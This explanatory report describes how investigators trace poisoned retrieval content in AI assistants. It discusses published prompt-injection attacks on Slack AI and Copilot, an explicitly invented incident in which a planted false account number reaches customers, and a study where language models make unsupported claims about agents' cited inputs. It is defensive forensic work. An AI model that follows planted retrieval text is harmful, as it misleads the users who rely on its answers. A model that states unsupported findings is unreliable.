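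The choice of questions also makes the citations less surprising. If an outlet invents a story and few others mention it, a search for that story is likely to return the outlet's own pages. In flyingpenguin's account of an earlier study by researchers in Manchester and Bern, chatbots cited a Russian disinformation network mainly when a prompt matched stories found only there. The researchers attributed this to a lack of better sources. The pages could still have caused the false answers, but they could have ranked well without special manipulation.

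Miller counts 437 different links to the foundation's material across a network of related sites, and describes the effect as one source made to look like many. An investigator should therefore compare the pages' text before treating several citations as independent support.

Demos also argues that the foundation set up its pages for AI systems to read. Miller reports that 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. According to flyingpenguin, a standard WordPress plugin adds the setting that Demos treated as a sign of deliberate targeting, and the same setting appears on Demos's own website. The evidential value of such a setting depends on how common it is elsewhere:

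$$\frac{P(\text{setting}\mid\text{site targets AI})}{P(\text{setting}\mid\text{ordinary site})}$$

If 98% of sites that target AI had the setting and 80% of ordinary sites did too, the ratio would be about 1.2, and the setting would be almost no evidence of intent. The 80% is hypothetical, and investigators would need to measure the real figure on comparable sites.

Replies from two of the companies limit how far the results apply to ordinary users. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the researchers had used a model, since retired, that was available to developers but not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the basic model in the study from its finished assistant. Because OpenAI's model has been retired, other researchers can no longer repeat that part of the test on it.

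In a summary quoted in The Living Library's *GEO for Geopolitics*, Demos says these techniques are "already influencing the outputs of leading AI services". The citations make this plausible, but logs of the retrieved text, or a comparison of outputs with search on and off, would be much stronger evidence.

### Which cases become public

The attacks on Slack AI and Copilot show that planted text could control real products. They provide little evidence about how easily an investigator could have traced that text, because the researchers knew from the start what they had planted. An investigator who starts from a complaint about a false answer has to find the planted text among thousands of messages or files.

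Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work. A team might try twenty products and describe only the two where the attack worked, so readers could not calculate a success rate. PromptArmor and Forcepoint sell security products, which gives them a commercial reason to publicise these dangers. Slack's patch is good evidence that PromptArmor had found a real problem, but readers can't tell from the patch or the disclosure how common such attacks are.

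Companies that trace an attack on their own systems may prefer not to publish it, because a full account could reveal customers' data or expose them to legal claims. Other incidents never reach an investigator. Suppose attackers plant equal numbers of false account numbers and blocker documents, and users notice 20% of the false account numbers but only 2% of the blockers. If companies trace and publish the same share of what users notice, the public record will contain ten false account numbers for every blocker, even though the two attacks were equally common.

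The three cases offer different evidence about exploitation, and counting them all as "no known victims" would hide the differences. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. Within days of receiving the report, Slack said only that it had no evidence so far of unauthorised access. The ConfusedPilot paper leaves open whether anyone had exploited the flaw it describes.

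## A worked reconstruction of one incident

The case in this section is invented, including the company, its records and all the counts. The published research cited alongside it is real.

Calder Broadband has a support assistant that answers customers' questions from its online help centre. On the morning of 24 June, a customer asks how to pay a bill by bank transfer, and the assistant gives an account number ending in 7730. Calder's own number ends in 2218. The customer phones to check before paying, and a member of staff reports the answer. The application retrieves five chunks per question, and the trace lists all five. Only one, from a page called "Ways to pay", contains the false number.

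Five records help to show when that chunk entered the knowledge base.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Vector store | The chunk, with a written date of 1 June |
| Query log | Entries from 25 May onwards, including a query that retrieved the chunk on 26 May |
| Weekly snapshots of the index | No such chunk on 10 May; the chunk is there on 17 May and in every later snapshot |
| Ingestion log | A job that processed the page on 12 May |
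| Help centre's page history | An edit to the page by a contractor's account on 11 May |

### Preserving the evidence

The investigator's first step is to suspend two scheduled deletions that will soon remove some of these records. Calder deletes query logs after 30 days, so the record of the 26 May retrieval will be gone by 26 June. The company also keeps only seven weekly snapshots. The next one, due on 28 June, will replace the 10 May snapshot, which is the only one without the chunk.

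Next, the investigator copies everything. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), guidance from an AI security industry coalition, calls for making forensic copies before containment, including the state of the vector database, and recommends keeping the model's raw output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds the exact model and system version and settings such as the temperature (which controls randomness) and the random seed. The investigator also copies the semantic cache and the assistant's saved memories. For each copy, the investigator records a hash, who made it and when, so that others can later check that the copy hasn't been changed.

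The investigator quarantines the chunk only after making copies, excluding it from searches without deleting it. CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned metadata in RAG systems goes from detection to quarantine, an alert, a manual review and a rebuild of the index. It has no step for making copies, although the framework's general guidance requires them. A team that followed only the playbook could lose evidence in the rebuild, which creates new embeddings and may reset the dates on every record.

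The investigator also makes the assistant refer all payment questions to staff until testing is complete, in case other pages contain the same false number.

### Resolving the conflict over the date

In *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey (2025) advises investigators to list the plausible explanations, work out what traces each would leave in the records, and look for those traces.

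| Explanation | What the records should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| The chunk first entered on 1 June | No trace of it in May | It is in three May snapshots, and a query retrieved it on 26 May |
| It entered on 12 May, and a re-index changed its date | The same date on nearly every chunk | 41,000 of 41,200 chunks have the date 1 June, and the job log lists a full re-index that night |
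| It entered on 12 May, and someone removed it and restored it on 1 June | A gap in the snapshots or the retrievals | There is no gap in the snapshots, and the log shows retrievals on most days |
| Someone falsified this chunk's date | A date that differs from those of neighbouring chunks | The dates are the same |

The re-index is the best explanation. Misleading dates often have innocent causes. Casey's example is file tunnelling, a Windows feature that can attach an old file's metadata to new content without anyone trying to backdate it.

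One retrieval in May rules out 1 June as the date of first entry, if the log refers to the same text and its clock was roughly right. The text needs checking because the re-index changed the chunk's identifier from "pay-17-c3", as in the log entry for 26 May, to "pay-17-c2", as in the live index. The snapshot of 24 May has the same text under the old identifier, and its hash matches the one in the log.

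The query log's clock would have to be at least five days slow for the retrieval to have happened on or after 1 June. Errors that large do occur. Casey (2002) reported in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* that five of 355 computers on a university network had clocks more than a year slow. But the snapshots come from a different machine, whose clock would also have to be slow, by about two weeks.

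The job numbers provide a check that does not depend on clocks. Dreier and colleagues put each kind of timing information on its own timeline and connect the timelines through events they share. Each entry in Calder's ingestion log has both a time and a job number, and the numbers only increase. Job 880 processed the payment page and job 901 was the re-index, so the page was in the system before the re-index.

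Misreading a time zone could still put the edit and the ingestion in the wrong order. Casey's 2002 paper includes a web server entry that could mean 04:42 on 8 March in London or 23:42 on 7 March in New York. Calder's page history records the edit at 17:25 British Summer Time on 11 May, which is 16:25 UTC. The ingestion log records 02:10 UTC on 12 May, so the connector fetched the page nearly ten hours after the edit.

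The investigator settles on 12 May, which makes the dwell time 43 days. Without the ingestion log, the investigator could still have used the edit and the 17 May snapshot to place it between 38 and 44 days. Accepting 1 June would have given only 23 days, and the investigator would then have looked for an edit in late May and assumed that the query log covered the whole period.

### Interpreting the replay counts

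The investigator reruns the search on a copy of the index and regenerates the answer with the same model version. Any reply containing the number ending in 7730 counts as bad.

| Contents of the index | Bad answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17 |
| Without the suspect chunk | 9 |
| Without the suspect chunk and a near-duplicate | 0 |

The test reproduced the incident 17 times out of 20, so later changes in the count are meaningful. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 62 to 97%.

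After the investigator removed the suspect chunk, the false number still appeared in 9 of 20 runs. If removing the chunk had made no difference, a fall this large would happen by chance only about 0.9% of the time. The chunk therefore matters, but something else is also producing the false number. The traces show that removing the chunk moved a near-duplicate from sixth place into the top five, so 45% is not the model's unaided error rate. The near-duplicate came from a printable version of the same page, which the connector had fetched in the same job, and a single edit had produced both chunks.

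Without the near-duplicate, none of the 20 runs gave the false number. Nothing else in the knowledge base appears to produce it for this question, although 20 clean runs are still consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. If the near-duplicate had no effect, there would be only about a 0.06% chance that all nine bad answers fell in the runs that included it.

The near-duplicate ranked sixth on 24 June, so it was not in the prompt and cannot have caused the reported answer. The best comparison for that answer is between runs with the suspect chunk, which produced 17 bad answers, and runs with neither chunk, which produced none. The investigator confirms the result by removing the suspect chunk from the frozen prompt, where no other text can take its place.

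If the investigator had quarantined only the suspect chunk and left the assistant answering payment questions, the assistant would have given the false number to nearly half the customers who asked this question. Attackers often plant several texts, so the investigator also searches the index copy for the false number and finds it only in these two chunks.

### Estimating how many customers it reached

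A forward search finds 61 retrievals of the suspect chunk in the 30 days of logs. The chunk was in the index for another 13 days before the logs begin. If the rate was the same then, the expected number of earlier retrievals is

$$\frac{61}{30}\times 13\approx 26$$

for a total of about 87. Chance alone could put the number for the unlogged days anywhere between about 14 and 38, even if the underlying rate was constant.

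The 61 retrievals may represent fewer than 61 victims. The same customer may have asked twice. Software may have left the chunk out of the prompt, or the model may have used another source. A customer who received the false number may have ignored it, or phoned to check, as the customer who reported it did. The investigator reads all 61 answers and finds the false number in 40. Most of the others concern due dates or direct debits, which the page also covers. Multiplying 61 by the 85% from the replay would have overestimated this count at 52, because the replay tested only the question most likely to produce the number.

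If the same share applies to the unlogged days, about 17 of the 26 answers contained the false number. This estimate doesn't show how many people paid the wrong account. To find out, Calder has to ask customers, and can start with those who say they paid a bill that its records show as unpaid.

The constant rate is the weakest part of the estimate. In the log, the chunk was retrieved about twice a day both before and after the re-index, so the re-index probably didn't affect how it ranked. But if Calder bills everyone on the 14th of the month and most payment questions come in the following week, the true number of earlier retrievals could be close to 61, because the 13 unlogged days and the 30 logged days would each contain one billing date. The number could also be much lower if a genuine page outranked the planted chunk until someone deleted that page in late May.

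The count leaves out customers who received the false number from the semantic cache. The near-duplicate needs its own forward search, because the retriever may have returned it for some questions without the suspect chunk.

### Cleaning up, retesting and notifying

Calder warns the customers behind the 40 answers as soon as it identifies them, and tells the bank that holds the account ending in 7730. It does not wait for the rest of the investigation, because a customer could make a payment at any time. The other work follows this order:

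1. **Repair the source.** The investigator restores the "Ways to pay" page to its version from before 11 May and regenerates the printable copy. If Calder deleted only the chunks, the connector would fetch the false number again on its next run. According to *Needle-in-RAG*, defences that reduce immediate harm often do not show what to remove or repair in the knowledge base. Here the payment page is mostly accurate, and deleting it would leave customers without other information they need.
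2. **Clear caches and derived text.** This includes stored answers, conversation memories and a weekly list of common questions that the assistant compiles from help pages. Calder keeps copies of anything it clears.
3. **Re-ingest the repaired pages and delete the quarantined chunks.** The copies made on 24 June remain in the evidence archive.
4. **Retest.** The investigator asks the original question and several paraphrases, through the same kind of account as the customer's. With 59 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of bad answers falls to about 5%. The assistant should also give the correct number, since a refusal would pass a test that looks only for the false one.
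5. **Complete the formal notifications.** CoSAI lists EU rules for personal data, critical infrastructure and financial institutions, as well as breach laws in all 50 US states, and recommends legal advice. A false account number does not necessarily involve a leak of personal data, so Calder's lawyers need to decide which rules apply.

Calder cannot tell which customers received the number between 12 and 24 May. If its sign-in records go back that far, it can write to everyone who used the assistant then. *SoK*, the review of agentic systems, recommends turning an incident into regression tests, which developers run after every change to check that old faults have not returned. Calder adds the customer's question to its tests. CoSAI suggests holding a review within one or two weeks.

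### Writing the findings

Each finding needs a confidence level and the record that supports it. Casey's seven-point scale, from C0 to C6, rates digital evidence by how difficult the sources would be to tamper with and how well they agree. The levels relevant here, from the 2025 version, are:

- **C0:** the evidence contradicts known facts.
- **C2:** there is only one source, and it would not be difficult to alter.
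- **C3:** the sources are harder to alter, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or there are unexplained inconsistencies.
- **C4:** several independent sources agree and are much harder to alter.

The scale does not suit replay results or estimates, so the investigator rates those in words. The "basis" column uses labels from *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents* (2026), which describes software for reconstructing what coding agents did. "Observed" marks a fact that appears directly in a record, "derived" a fact that follows from records by fixed rules, "inferred" an uncertain explanation, and "experimental" an estimate from a controlled test. The software reports any upgrade of an inference.

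| Finding | Basis | Confidence | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect chunk was in the prompt on 24 June | Observed | C4 | Trace, matching text in the index copy, and the customer's saved chat |
| The chunk caused the false answer | Experimental | High | 17 bad answers in 20 runs with it, none in 20 with neither chunk; frozen-prompt test |
| The chunk entered on 12 May, 43 days before discovery | Derived | C4 | Ingestion log, snapshots, query log and page history |
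| The chunk first entered on 1 June | Rejected | C0 | Snapshots and query log contradict it |
| The contractor's account added the false number on 11 May | Observed | C3 | Page history |
| The contractor did it deliberately | None | Unresolved | Sign-in records and an interview still needed |
| The log contains 61 retrievals of the chunk | Observed | C3 | Query log |
| There were about 26 earlier retrievals | Inferred | Low | Rate in the query log, assumed constant |

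The date gets C4 rather than a higher rating because one Calder administrator has access to all four systems. The finding about the contractor's account would fall to C2 if ordinary help-centre editors could alter the page history.

Casey warns against reporting "there were no communications" between two people when the examiner knows only that a search found none. The investigator should write that a search of the index copy for the false number found two chunks, not that the copy contained only two, because the search could have missed a number inside an image or one with unusual spacing.

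### Why a correct finding still needs its records

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence for the claims people base on it. An experiment on reconstructing events shows how easily an investigator could overlook a gap in the evidence.

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used saved logs of AI agents working in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agents had to list the inputs they were relying on by short labels such as "in-3". The researchers chose 64 actions and gave the records to two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to act as investigators.

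In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3". The models had to say which earlier records contained the account number and which of those the agent had cited. The answer to the second question is

$$J=H\cap\{m(b): b\in B\}$$

Here *H* is the set of earlier records that contain the number, *B* is the set of labels the agent cited, and *m* is a table that links each label to a record. The bill is in *H*, but without the table nobody can show that "in-3" refers to it, so the only justified answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

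This applied to 28 of the 64 cases. In the others, the agent's list was missing or empty, or no earlier record contained the value, so the table was not needed. The results for the 28 cases were:

| Model | Table supplied | Correctly said the evidence was insufficient | Correct and supported | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
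| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Sonnet found every record that contained the value in all 64 cases, whether or not the case required the table. Most of its guesses about the citations were also right, so it would have scored well on a test that checked only the final answers. Supplying the table raised the number of answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, and the main benefit was that someone could now check the answers.

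Asking a second model would not have solved the problem. Without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Replacing the labels with random ones reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14 but left Sonnet's at 26. Even with the table, each model got 15 of the 64 cases wrong. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels was right in all 64, and reported insufficient evidence when the table was missing. An investigator who uses a language model to summarise logs should check links like these with a script.

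The agents' written explanations did not help find the value either. In a separate comparison, adding them to the tool logs lowered Luna's score from 60 to 55 out of 64 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

Yun and colleagues deliberately removed the tables, so their experiment does not show how often real systems lose them. The cases came from 13 tasks in one simulated bank, each model answered once per condition, and no human investigators took part. Even a supported citation is only the agent's account of what it used.

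Calder's investigator had a similar problem, because the re-index had changed the chunk's identifier. Without the old snapshot or the hash in the query log, the investigator might naturally have assumed that "pay-17-c3" was the chunk with the false number. The assumption would have been correct, but because it was unverified, the retrieval on 26 May could not have counted as evidence against 1 June.
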